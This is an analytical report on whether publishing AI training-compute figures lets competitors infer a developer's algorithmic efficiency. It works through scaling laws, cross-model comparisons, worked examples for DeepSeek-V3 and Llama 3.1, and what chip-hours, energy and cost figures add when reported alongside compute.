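# Whether Reporting AI Training Compute Reveals Competitively Sensitive Efficiency Information

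## Training compute, algorithmic efficiency and the case against reporting

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Regulators and researchers ask developers for this figure because it gives a rough idea of how capable a model is and how much it cost to make. Some developers refuse to publish it. They argue that anyone who compares the figure with the model's public test results can work out how efficiently the company trains, and that they should not have to give competitors this information. Whether they are right depends partly on how training works, and partly on what competitors already know and could do with the information.

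### How a training run becomes a number

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement called the architecture. To train it, a developer feeds it text in small pieces called tokens (words or parts of words), has it predict each next token, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, define training compute as the total number of operations this process takes. Most of these operations today are floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are additions and multiplications of numbers with a fractional part. Chip makers give speed in FLOP per second, which is easy to confuse with FLOP because the abbreviations are nearly the same. In Heim and Koessler's example, one Nvidia A100 chip has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second, so a week at that speed is about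 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

Nobody needs to count the operations one by one. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived a shortcut. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change costs about twice as much, another 4. So:

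training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The shortcut suits dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only part of the network, so *ÜberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, uses only their active parameters in the formula.

*Apertus* (2025) describes a Swiss open model that can be used to check the shortcut. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens. The shortcut gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the developers' own estimate is about 7% higher, at 6.74 × 10²⁴.

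The number still depends on what is counted. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, guidance from an industry body whose members include Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, recommends leaving out discarded versions of a model and calculations that the software repeats only to save memory. The resulting figure covers the final training run. Experiments and failed attempts count toward a larger total, R&D compute. Published figures can differ even for a small open model. *ÜberWeb* lists SmolLM3-3B at 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, while *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) gives 9.9 × 10²² for the same model and the same 11 trillion tokens. The second figure is about half the first, as would be expected if it counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation.

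### Scaling laws and algorithmic efficiency

Training with more compute generally produces a better model. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of many sizes and found that loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, falls along a smooth curve called a power law as parameters, data or compute increase. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Such relationships are known as scaling laws. But the loss falls slowly. With the exponent of 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues fitted for compute, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss would take roughly a million times as much compute.

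Developers use these curves to plan. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting a curve to small models trained the same way as GPT-4, with at most one ten-thousandth of its compute. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. A similar extrapolation, from models trained with at most one thousandth of the compute, predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems.

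Scaling laws are regularities in data and are not guaranteed to hold. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats a scaling law as a local empirical model, because different experimental conditions can produce different slopes. A curve that fits one developer's models may therefore not fit another's, partly because some developers get more performance from each operation.

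Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute, through better methods, architecture or data. Suppose developers A and B each release a model that scores 80% on the same exam, but A used 10²⁵ FLOP to train its model and B used 10²⁴. B used a tenth of the compute, so its efficiency factor relative to A is 10. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency factor, so B's effective compute is 10²⁵ FLOP.

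Part of a model's apparent efficiency can come from compute already used to train another model. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* describes small models trained to imitate the outputs of an existing 8-billion-parameter model, a technique called distillation. The small models were competitive on multilingual tests with others of similar size that had used up to ten times as much compute. One with 1.5 billion parameters took 0.8 × 10²² FLOP, against 5.6 × 10²² for the comparable SmolLM2-1.7B. But the smaller figure leaves out the 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP that the developers had already used to train the 8-billion-parameter model.

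*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that the compute developers need to reach a given capability differs by a factor of up to 61, and that a meaningful part of efficiency gains is proprietary. Developers therefore do seem to have efficiency information to protect.

### Why anyone asks for the figure

Training compute appeals to regulators largely for practical reasons. A company can calculate it before training starts, long before anyone can test the model. It also combines the number of parameters and the number of training examples in a single figure, an advantage the European Commission notes in guidelines quoted in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Regulators can use compute as a stand-in for capability and as a trigger for legal duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*,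 a model that used more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language, images or video will usually count as general-purpose under EU law; heavier duties start at a higher level.

The Commission describes training compute as an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", according to the law firm Slaughter and May's note *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* gives an example from two older OpenAI models. OpenAI gave o1 more training in step-by-step reasoning than GPT-4o had received, and let it think for longer when answering. The score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, rose from 48% to 77%. Because these changes took little additional training compute, a compute figure would have done little to predict the improvement.

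Energy use is another reason to ask for disclosure. The Apertus developers estimated that their largest run used about 5 gigawatt-hours, assuming 4,096 chips ran for 90 days at 560 watts each. To make a similar estimate, an outsider who knew only the FLOP total would have to guess the type of chip and how much of its peak speed the training used. Even a good estimate for one run misses part of the footprint, since developers train many iterations of a model and may release only the last, as *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) points out.

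Researchers and policymakers also want the figure simply because developers have it and they do not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats such information asymmetries as a problem in their own right, though it focuses mostly on training data and safety testing. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, proposes that companies share expected compute together with the run's length, the dataset's size and the capabilities they expect. Scaling laws imply that these should roughly agree, so officials could use compute as a cross-check and ask further questions if they found a mismatch.

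How much a company reveals by reporting training compute depends on who receives the figure and how exact it is. Under public disclosure, everyone can see it, including competitors. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic scorecard of AI companies, requires public disclosure to only one significant figure, according to *What Carries Forward?* (2026), so 7 × 10²⁴ would be enough for Apertus. Under regulator-only reporting, the developer gives the figure to a public authority that must keep it confidential. Threshold notification reveals less, because the developer states only that a model's training compute exceeds a set level. A company might reasonably accept one of these and refuse another, and people arguing about "reporting compute" often go wrong by not specifying which they mean.

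### Where developers have raised the objection

The best-known refusal to disclose training compute came in March 2023, with GPT-4. OpenAI's technical report gave test results but no details of the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method. The company cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models", and gave no separate reason for withholding compute. The report included graphs of performance against compute, but OpenAI had rescaled the axis so that GPT-4 stood at 1. Readers could see how steeply the company's models improved with compute, but not how many operations it took to train any of them. OpenAI also said it planned to give further technical details to some outside parties, who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of disclosure.

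Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, more explicitly ranked competition above safety as a reason for secrecy. Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says ...*, a Fortune article, reports him as saying that the secrecy was primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment" and OpenAI did not want rivals to replicate its work quickly. He said safety would become an important reason later, once models could easily do serious harm. Sutskever was talking about the whole recipe, and his explanation does not establish how much the compute total alone would have helped anyone copy it.

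Google has since made a narrower claim, which concerns compute in combination with other facts. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reproduces Google's claim that FLOP numbers "along with parameters" could give competitors an idea of the company's proprietary approach.

Belfield, who favours sharing more, suggests that companies may regard the expected compute figure as sensitive even on its own, because it could give competitors insight into a model's performance and into cost structures, since compute is a large part of a model's cost. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $7 million in 2024, on what they call a rather optimistic assumption about rental rates, and that ten times the compute would cost about ten times as much. Belfield is discussing information that companies share before training, when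 a rival could use the figure only to get some idea of how good the model will be. Once the model is released and everyone can test it, a rival could compare its performance with the compute used to get some idea of the developer's algorithmic efficiency.

Companies and governments had already agreed on a general principle for such cases. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies made the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they agreed to be publicly transparent about how they assess and manage risk, unless openness would increase risk or expose commercially sensitive information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Companies that keep details from the public are still expected to give them to trusted actors such as their home governments, where appropriate. The text does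 not mention training compute, but the same proportionality test could be applied to it, and commercial sensitivity alone would not be enough to justify withholding information.

### The argument in four premises

None of these statements spells out the whole case against reporting. Put together and filled in where they are silent, they come to something like this:

1. A model's training compute, set beside its public performance, reveals how efficient the developer's methods are.
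2. Competitors do not already know this.
3. Knowing it would help them, or would hurt the developer that disclosed it.
4. The harm outweighs the value of reporting, and a better design of the reporting would not avoid it.

The claim that compute figures reveal efficiency has some support from Heim and Koessler, who want regulators to use compute. They warn that publishing effective compute alongside training compute could expose a company's algorithmic progress, since dividing the first by the second gives the efficiency factor. They do not say this of training compute alone, and they count it as an advantage of that metric that outsiders can verify it without seeing proprietary details. The risk from reporting training compute alone therefore depends largely on whether a competitor can use public test scores to estimate effective compute, which is the amount a reference developer would have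 needed.

Competitors already know more about some models than others. If a developer has published the number of parameters and training tokens, anyone can estimate training compute by multiplying the two numbers together and then by six, as *ÜberWeb* does for about a dozen models. In those cases, reporting compute adds little. OpenAI published neither number for GPT-4, so an outsider would have had to estimate its compute another way.

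The claim that reporting compute harms developers covers two kinds of harm. Rivals might learn something they can use, such as that the same performance is possible with less compute and that a way to achieve it is worth looking for. A company with unusually good methods would worry about this. Disclosure might also damage a developer without teaching rivals any technique, for instance by showing customers and investors that it used ten times as much compute as a competitor for the same result, which would worry a company with poor methods.

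The objection to public disclosure depends on all four premises. It fails if the compute figure reveals little, if rivals already have it or can't use it, or if rounding it or restricting who sees it would remove most of the damage. The objection to reporting only to a regulator also requires that the figure leaks or is shared beyond the regulator, since competitors would otherwise learn nothing.

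## How a compute figure becomes an estimate of efficiency

The case against reporting starts from the claim that a model's training compute, set beside its public test scores, reveals how efficiently its developer trains. When two models score the same, the calculation is a single division. Suppose performance depends only on effective compute, which is an efficiency factor E multiplied by training compute C. If models A and B perform equally well, their effective compute must be equal:

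E(A) × C(A) = E(B) × C(B), so E(B) / E(A) = C(A) / C(B)

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) calls this ratio the compute-equivalent gain and applies it to single inventions as well as whole models. The ratio is always a comparison, so a compute figure can't be used to estimate efficiency without another model of known compute to compare it with.

Two models rarely score exactly the same, though, so an outsider has to know how much compute a given improvement in score usually takes. Estimating that means comparing many models.

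### What 809 models show

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* compares the training compute of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. Its authors, Matthias Mertens, Natalia Fischl-Lanzoni and Neil Thompson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), calculated each model's compute with the usual shortcut, six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. They also corrected the scores for lucky guesses, which lowers a raw score of 75.9% to 73.2%, for example.

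They then converted each score to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 60% has 0.405 and 90% has about 2.2. Scores bunch up as they approach 100%, but log-odds keep rising roughly in line with the logarithm of compute, so a straight line fits reasonably well:

log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

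The period effect covers techniques that spread through the whole field. Releases fall into three periods, and all models in the same period share the same effect. The developer effect is the "secret sauce" of the title, a term Mertens and colleagues use broadly to include good datasets and access to stronger teacher models as well as clever methods. The remainder is specific to each model. Dividing any of these effects by 0.79 and raising 10 to the power of the result gives an efficiency factor.

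Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to lift a score from 50% to 69%, or from 90% to 95%. Models from the last period, July 2024 to March 2025, have an advantage of 0.69 in log-odds over those from the first, equivalent to 7.5 times the efficiency. Models from the middle period have almost the same advantage, so shared progress does not look steady in these data. Relative to a group of small developers, the efficiency factors for major developers range from 2.3 for DeepSeek to about 61 for Microsoft and Nvidia, so the widest gap between two major developers is about 27-fold.

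Individual models vary more than that. After allowing for compute, period and developer, a model at the 90th percentile on MMLU-Pro was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. On MATH Level 5, a test of difficult mathematics problems, the gap was 186-fold. One model therefore gives only a rough idea of how good its developer's methods are overall. If the spread on MMLU-Pro is symmetrical, about one model in five differs from its developer's typical efficiency by a factor of more than 6.4.

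Efficiency mattered least among the best models. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of frontier performance to compute. The share was 77% for Llama 2 70B, the top scorer in their first period, and 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the top scorer in their last. Efficiency mattered a great deal for lower-scoring models. The least compute any major developer used to reach a score of 15% fell 50-fold over the full period, and nearly 8,000-fold when the researchers included small developers.

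The efficiency estimates depend on the compute figures, which are guesses for the leading closed models. For 16 models, the researchers took parameter and token counts from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that publishes estimates, because they knew of no other source. The study used a figure of 10^27.6 FLOP, or roughly 4 × 10²⁷, for GPT-4.5. If OpenAI used a tenth of that, the model was ten times as efficient as the study implies. An official figure would remove this error, and to that extent disclosure would clearly reveal information about efficiency.

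The open models have better-documented inputs, but they are not fully independent of one another. The researchers found token counts for 211 base models, which account for 770 entries on the public leaderboard that supplied most of their data. Many entries are adapted versions of the same base models, so the data contain far fewer than 809 separate large training runs.

### Turning a gap in scores into an efficiency factor

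Suppose a model scores 60% when the fitted line predicts 50% for its compute and release date. The gap in log-odds is 0.405. Dividing by 0.79 gives 0.513, and 10^0.513 is about 3.3, so a typical developer would have needed about 3.3 times as much compute to get the same score.

Test scores are not exact, however. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports two scores for Meta's largest Llama 3 model on MMLU, an older test: 87.3% with five worked examples, and 88.6% with no examples but step-by-step reasoning. If the 60% score were off by up to two points in either direction, the efficiency factor could be anywhere from 2.6 to 4.2.

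The slope of the line matters even more. Mertens and colleagues split major developers' models into two halves by compute and found a slope of 1.10 for the lower-compute half and 0.47 for the higher-compute half. The table gives the efficiency factor for a model with a predicted score of 50%, by actual score and assumed slope.

| Models used to fit the line | Slope | Scores 58% | Scores 60% | Scores 62% |
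|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 809 models | 0.79 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| Major developers, smaller models | 1.10 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Major developers, larger models | 0.47 | 4.9 | 7.4 | 11.2 |

Extra compute raises the scores of larger models more slowly, so each point gained, or mismeasured, implies a bigger difference in efficiency. The same error in a score also distorts the estimate more near the top of a test. With the 0.79 slope, a rise from 60% to 62% multiplies the estimated efficiency by 1.3, while a rise from 96% to 98% multiplies it by 8. A test that strong models have nearly mastered is therefore close to useless for comparing their efficiency.

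### Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3

Published figures for two older open models show how the method works. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives its training compute as 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which agrees with the shortcut for 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in December 2024, describes a model that has 671 billion parameters, uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. For the 37 billion active parameters, the shortcut gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

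The raw scores on MMLU-Pro were 73.3% for Llama and 75.9% for DeepSeek-V3. If we treat these scores as equal, DeepSeek-V3 was between 11 and 12 times as efficient, based on FLOP. Sanderson and colleagues also got about 11 by dividing Meta's 30.84 million chip-hours by DeepSeek's 2.79 million, but they warned that the two companies had used different chips. Using the 0.79 slope to adjust for DeepSeek-V3's slightly higher score raises the FLOP-based estimate to about 17. The estimate would also change with the choice of test. The two models scored about the same on MMLU, but on the science test GPQA, DeepSeek-V3 scored 59.1% and Llama 51.1%.

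Mertens and colleagues, by contrast, estimate DeepSeek's efficiency factor at only 2.3. Part of the difference comes from the baseline, because their factor compares DeepSeek with small developers, while the raw ratio compares it with Meta. The baseline cannot explain all of it, because they estimate Meta's factor at about 4.8, which would make Meta twice as efficient as DeepSeek. The 2.3 is also an average over all of DeepSeek's models in the data, and V3 may have been more efficient than the others.

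The method of counting probably matters more. The MIT study's appendix lists DeepSeek-V3 at 10^25.8 FLOP, or about 6 × 10²⁵. The shortcut gives this result if one uses all 671 billion parameters, but only one-eighteenth as much if one uses just the active ones. DeepSeek-V3 took about one and a half times as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B by the higher count, and less than a tenth as much by the lower count.

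This also weakens a check on the study's main result. The researchers repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect.ai estimates to make sure those estimates weren't driving the findings. DeepSeek-V3 then became the best recent model, and compute still appeared to explain most of the progress since Llama 2 70B. But the appendix reports that compute grew about 80-fold between those two models, while a calculation using active parameters gives only about fourfold growth. The four parts of the published breakdown for this pair also sum to 1.2, although the stated total is 2.5. Compute may still be the main driver of progress at the frontier, but this check is weaker evidence for that than it appears.

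Even if compute were counted perfectly, the estimates for individual developers would be imprecise. Statistical error in the developer effect alone gives a 95% range of about 0.6 to 8 for DeepSeek's factor and 0.2 to about 550 for OpenAI's. The ranking also depends on which models are included. The published coefficients imply that DeepSeek is half as efficient as Meta across all 809 models, about equally efficient when the sample includes only major developers, and seven times as efficient among those developers' larger models.

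### Other reasons a model can look efficient

Dividing one compute figure by another to estimate efficiency assumes that the developer's efficiency explains the whole difference. Several other factors can produce the same difference, and some have little to do with better training methods.

Distillation, which made the small Apertus models seem to need so little training compute, is probably the most important of these below the frontier. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, the model it imitated, with about 3% of the compute. Anyone who saw only the small model's figure would conclude that its developer had become more than thirty times as efficient. DeepSeek-V3 is a milder case. DeepSeek trained it partly on reasoning from one of its R1-series models, and the 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP figure excludes the compute used to make that model.

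Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that distillation reduces the compute needed to match an existing model's capabilities, but does not let a developer go further with the same compute. A competitor trying to build the next frontier model would learn little from finding out that a distilled model took little compute to train.

Synthetic data, which is training text written by another model, causes a similar problem. According to Epoch AI, generating this data for Microsoft's phi-4 took compute equal to about 25% of the pre-training budget. The text came from GPT-4o, a stronger model that OpenAI had trained at its own expense. Microsoft's very high efficiency factor in the MIT study may be partly due to this practice. The reporting rules determine whether a reported total should include such compute.

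Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers, can raise some scores out of proportion to the compute it uses. DeepSeek applied it to V3's base model to make the reasoning model R1-Zero. According to Epoch AI, this raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 10% to 71%, using about a fifth as much compute as the original pre-training. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that early reasoning models improved as much on three science and mathematics benchmarks as they would have with about ten times the pre-training compute.

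Reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer a question, which training compute figures don't include. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models for this reason. The exclusion was sensible, but it means their line doesn't cover the kind of model that now leads the field.

OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it put more effort into the later training of a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Yet *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines 38 tests into one scale of capability, places GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting at 2.65 and GPT-4.5 at 2.09. Using the paper's average slope between capability and compute, that gap corresponds to about 28 times the compute. The slopes for three generations of Meta's Llama models give a range from 16 to just over 100 times. OpenAI's efficiency therefore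 apparently improved at least 16-fold between the two models, but some unknown part of this came from letting GPT-5 reason for longer.

Developers also prioritize different abilities. On the same combined scale, Anthropic's Claude models did better than expected on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images, while some of Google's Gemini models did the reverse. A competitor could therefore make either company look more efficient by choosing the benchmark. A developer that tuned its model to a popular benchmark would also look more efficient on that benchmark, even if the model was no better at anything else.

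Developers sometimes train a small model far past the point where a larger model would have learned more from the same compute, because the small model is cheaper to run. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta says it did this with its smaller models. These models look inefficient if judged by training compute alone, but they saved Meta money on every later use.

### Efficiency that depends on scale

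The formula also assumes that a developer's efficiency factor is the same for models of every size. Sanderson and colleagues question this by dividing innovations into two kinds. Compute-independent innovations help about equally at every scale. Their examples include rotary positional embeddings, which encode each token's position in the text, and FlashAttention, which speeds up one of the model's main calculations. Compute-dependent innovations help mostly in large training runs, and may do nothing or even harm in small ones. Their examples of this kind include the transformer, which is the architecture behind nearly all current language models, and the mixture-of-experts design that DeepSeek-V3 uses.

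An experiment tested the distinction by training small models at two sizes. The compute-independent techniques together produced a compute-equivalent gain of up to 3.5. The compute-dependent techniques made the smaller model worse than the baseline, and at the larger size they roughly matched it. This fits the theory, though neither model was large enough to test whether these techniques eventually outperform the baseline, as the theory says they should.

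Other experiments support this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares transformers with the older LSTM architecture. According to Epoch AI's summary, the modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000 times, mostly from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and data. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the trend is untested over the remaining five orders of magnitude.

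*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) takes such results as conclusive evidence that the simple formula, capability as efficiency times compute, is wrong. It suggests that developers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they were planning large runs, in which case a company short of compute might find methods that suit small ones. The MIT study offers weaker evidence. When Mertens and colleagues let the slope differ between periods, it was somewhat steeper in the later ones, as one would expect if newer methods worked better at scale, but the change was not statistically significant.

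If efficiency depends on scale, one compute figure reveals less than the formula suggests. It gives a single point on the developer's curve of performance against compute, but a competitor planning a run ten times as large would want to know the slope. OpenAI's GPT-4 graphs showed the slope, but their rescaled axis hid the absolute amount of compute.

### How fast the whole field improves

Comparing models released at different times requires a further correction, because everyone's methods improve. Suppose B matches A's score a year later with a tenth of the compute. If efficiency across the field rises 2.5-fold a year, B's developer is about four times as efficient as the field, but if it rises tenfold a year, B's developer has only kept up.

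Both rates are serious estimates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), a GovAI paper, provides the lower and more recent one. It pools four earlier estimates to reach about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 7.5. This figure mainly reflects the fall in compute needed to run a model at a given level of performance, so it is an imperfect guide to training. For training, Epoch AI's best guess in February 2026 was about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate lies between 2 and 50.

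Other estimates fall on both sides of these. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of two to six times a year, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed "maybe ~4x/year" in a 2025 remark that *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes. At the high end, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute any developer has used to match an existing level of capability. This measures progress in catching up, which distillation can help a great deal, rather than how fast the frontier improves.

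The central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* is a sixfold improvement a year, but it also depends on the slope. The result is fourfold, fivefold or twentyfold depending on which generation of Llama models is used to calculate the slope. Comparing just two models can produce absurd rates. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the compute. Epoch AI notes that this would imply a 5¹²-fold improvement a year, or more than 200 million-fold.

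Selection bias can also distort these estimates, and more data would not necessarily fix it. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that estimates can be wrong if developers choose how much compute to use partly based on how good their methods are. A company with an unusually good method might well spend more money on training with it. Its model then performs well because of both the method and the extra compute, but researchers can see only the compute and may attribute too much of the performance to it. According to Epoch AI, this could mean that algorithmic progress was up to nine times slower than one of the best-known estimates. The MIT study's developer effects account for lasting differences between companies, but not for a company that spends more when it has a good idea.

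### How precise an estimate from one figure can be

For frontier models, a published compute figure probably lets a competitor estimate efficiency to within about a factor of ten, even though the figure itself may be accurate to within a few percent. Most of the uncertainty comes from the slow improvement of large models with added compute, from tests that the best models have nearly mastered, and from reasoning training. A competitor could probably recognise a thirtyfold advantage, but would struggle to tell a twofold advantage from a fivefold one.

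Estimates can be more accurate for models below the frontier. Scores there rise more steeply with compute, so errors in the score matter less, and many open models with known compute are available for comparison. An estimate within a factor of two or three seems realistic for two models from the same period, trained in similar ways and without a stronger teacher. But distillation and synthetic data distort the comparison most often for small models. Even a good estimate for one small model is a poor guide to its developer's other models, because models from the same company differ so much.

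A training compute figure reveals efficiency only roughly. It can show a very large advantage, but not whether the advantage came from the architecture, the data or another company's model.

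## What compute reveals when combined with other reported figures

How sensitive a compute figure is depends a lot on what the developer reports with it. Simple arithmetic links compute to a model's size, data, chips and cost, so publishing those figures too can help explain why the model looks efficient. Google, for example, objected to FLOP numbers "along with parameters".

The cost of a training run is a product of three things:

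cost = FLOP × chip-hours per FLOP × price per chip-hour

Better algorithms reach the same capability with fewer FLOP. Better use of hardware gets more operations out of each chip-hour, and better purchasing lowers the price of each chip-hour. A competitor who compares a compute total with test scores learns mainly about algorithms, and would need further figures to learn about hardware use or purchasing.

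| Reported together with compute | What an outsider can calculate | How |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | Active parameters | compute ÷ (6 × tokens) |
| Chip-hours and type of chip | Hardware utilisation | compute ÷ (chip-seconds × peak speed) |
| Energy | Operations per joule | compute ÷ joules |
| Money | Price per operation | money ÷ compute |

### Tokens and model size

DeepSeek-V3 is a good test of the first calculation because its developer has published the number of active parameters. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up paper by DeepSeek's engineers, puts the training compute at about 250 billion FLOP per token. Over 14.8 trillion tokens, that comes to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Someone who knew only this total and the token count would divide the total by six times the token count and get 42 billion active parameters.

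The true number is 37 billion. The estimate is 13% too high mainly because the shortcut ignores the extra operations needed for attention, the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones. For Llama 3.1 405B, the same division gives 406 billion.

A competitor couldn't tell from this calculation that DeepSeek-V3 has another 634 billion parameters. But if they saw a model with about 42 billion active parameters match one with 405 billion, they would have good reason to suspect a mixture-of-experts design.

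Training compute alone determines only the product of model size and the amount of training data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list two unnamed language models with nearly the same compute, 1.3 × 10²³ and 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The first has 600 million parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, while the second has 2.6 billion parameters and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens.

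A competitor can sometimes guess how a developer divided its compute between model size and training data, even if the developer doesn't report it. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's scaling laws recommended a 402-billion-parameter model for a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Meta built one with 405 billion. Anyone who knew the budget and the scaling laws would have guessed the size almost exactly. This only works if the developer chose the size that makes best use of training compute, which the developer of the 600-million-parameter model plainly did not.

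### What active parameters suggest about serving costs

Generating text requires only the forward pass, which takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token. DeepSeek-V3 therefore uses about 74 billion FLOP per token and Llama 3.1 405B about 810 billion. NVIDIA lists a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second for its H100 chip in a common 16-bit format, and DeepSeek's H800 chips have the same peak. At $2 per chip-hour, the rental price DeepSeek assumes, a million tokens would cost at least 4 cents for DeepSeek-V3 and 45 cents for Llama.

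Suppose a company charges $1 per million tokens for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. Computing would cost 4% of that price if the company's chips ran at full speed, and 42% if they ran at a tenth of full speed. Knowing only the number of active parameters is therefore not enough to tell whether the margin is very good or fairly ordinary.

Speeds far below the peak are likely. Zhao and colleagues explain that when a model generates text one token at a time, the chips spend much of their time fetching data from memory instead of calculating. The model must also store information about the earlier text, and the amount depends on its design. DeepSeek-V3 stores about 70 kilobytes per token, while Llama 3.1 405B stores 516. Speed also depends on the connections between chips. In a theoretical calculation, faster connections raised DeepSeek-V3's maximum speed from 67 to about 1,200 tokens per second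 for each user.

A rival who knows a model's active parameters can estimate a lower limit on its serving costs and roughly compare it with another model, but gets only a hint of its profit margin.

### Chip-hours and utilisation

Meta's model card, which Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* reproduces, gives 30.84 million H100-hours for training the 405-billion-parameter model. At peak speed, the chips could have performed 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations in that time. Meta reports 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so utilisation was about 35%.

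Meta's own paper reports 38–43% utilisation, but for the main training configurations while they were running. Hardware failures probably explain little of the gap. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, estimates that failures reduced Llama 3's utilisation by around 1%. Some of the chip-hours may have gone to later training that the FLOP figure excludes.

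For DeepSeek-V3, 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP over 2.664 million GPU-hours of pre-training gives 39% of peak speed, which matches the 38.94% that Zhao and colleagues report. They also report 43.73% for the same training setup, by counting attention operations that efficient software skips. Using the simpler 3.3 × 10²⁴ total gives 35%, the same as Llama. The choice of peak speed makes a bigger difference, because the H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which DeepSeek used for much of the training. Measuring against that peak would halve all of these percentages.

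Knowing a developer's utilisation is probably less valuable to a rival than knowing its algorithmic efficiency, because utilisation varies less. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20–60% for language models, so even an outstanding engineering team would have about a threefold advantage over a poor one. Estimated gaps in algorithmic efficiency between major developers are as large as 27-fold.

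Chip-hours can also help readers estimate how much training data a developer used when it chose not to publish the amount. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives 2.1 million H100-hours and 5.13 billion active parameters for the larger of two open models, but describes the training data only as "trillions of tokens". Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its methods, says large training runs typically achieve 30–50% utilisation. If all the hours went to pre-training at that utilisation, the model was trained on between 73 and 121 trillion tokens.

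That looks high, since the Qwen3 models listed in *ÜberWeb* were trained on 36 trillion tokens. Perhaps part of the time went to reinforcement learning, or utilisation was unusually low. With a FLOP total for pre-training, a reader could calculate the number of tokens by division, without having to guess utilisation. The compute figure would be sensitive here mostly because of what OpenAI had already published.

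### Energy and money

Dividing the total training compute for *Apertus*, 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP, by its total energy use, about 5 gigawatt-hours (1.8 × 10¹³ joules), gives roughly 370 billion FLOP per joule. The energy estimate allows for overheads and downtime. Counting only the 6 million chip-hours used by the main run raises the result to about 560 billion.

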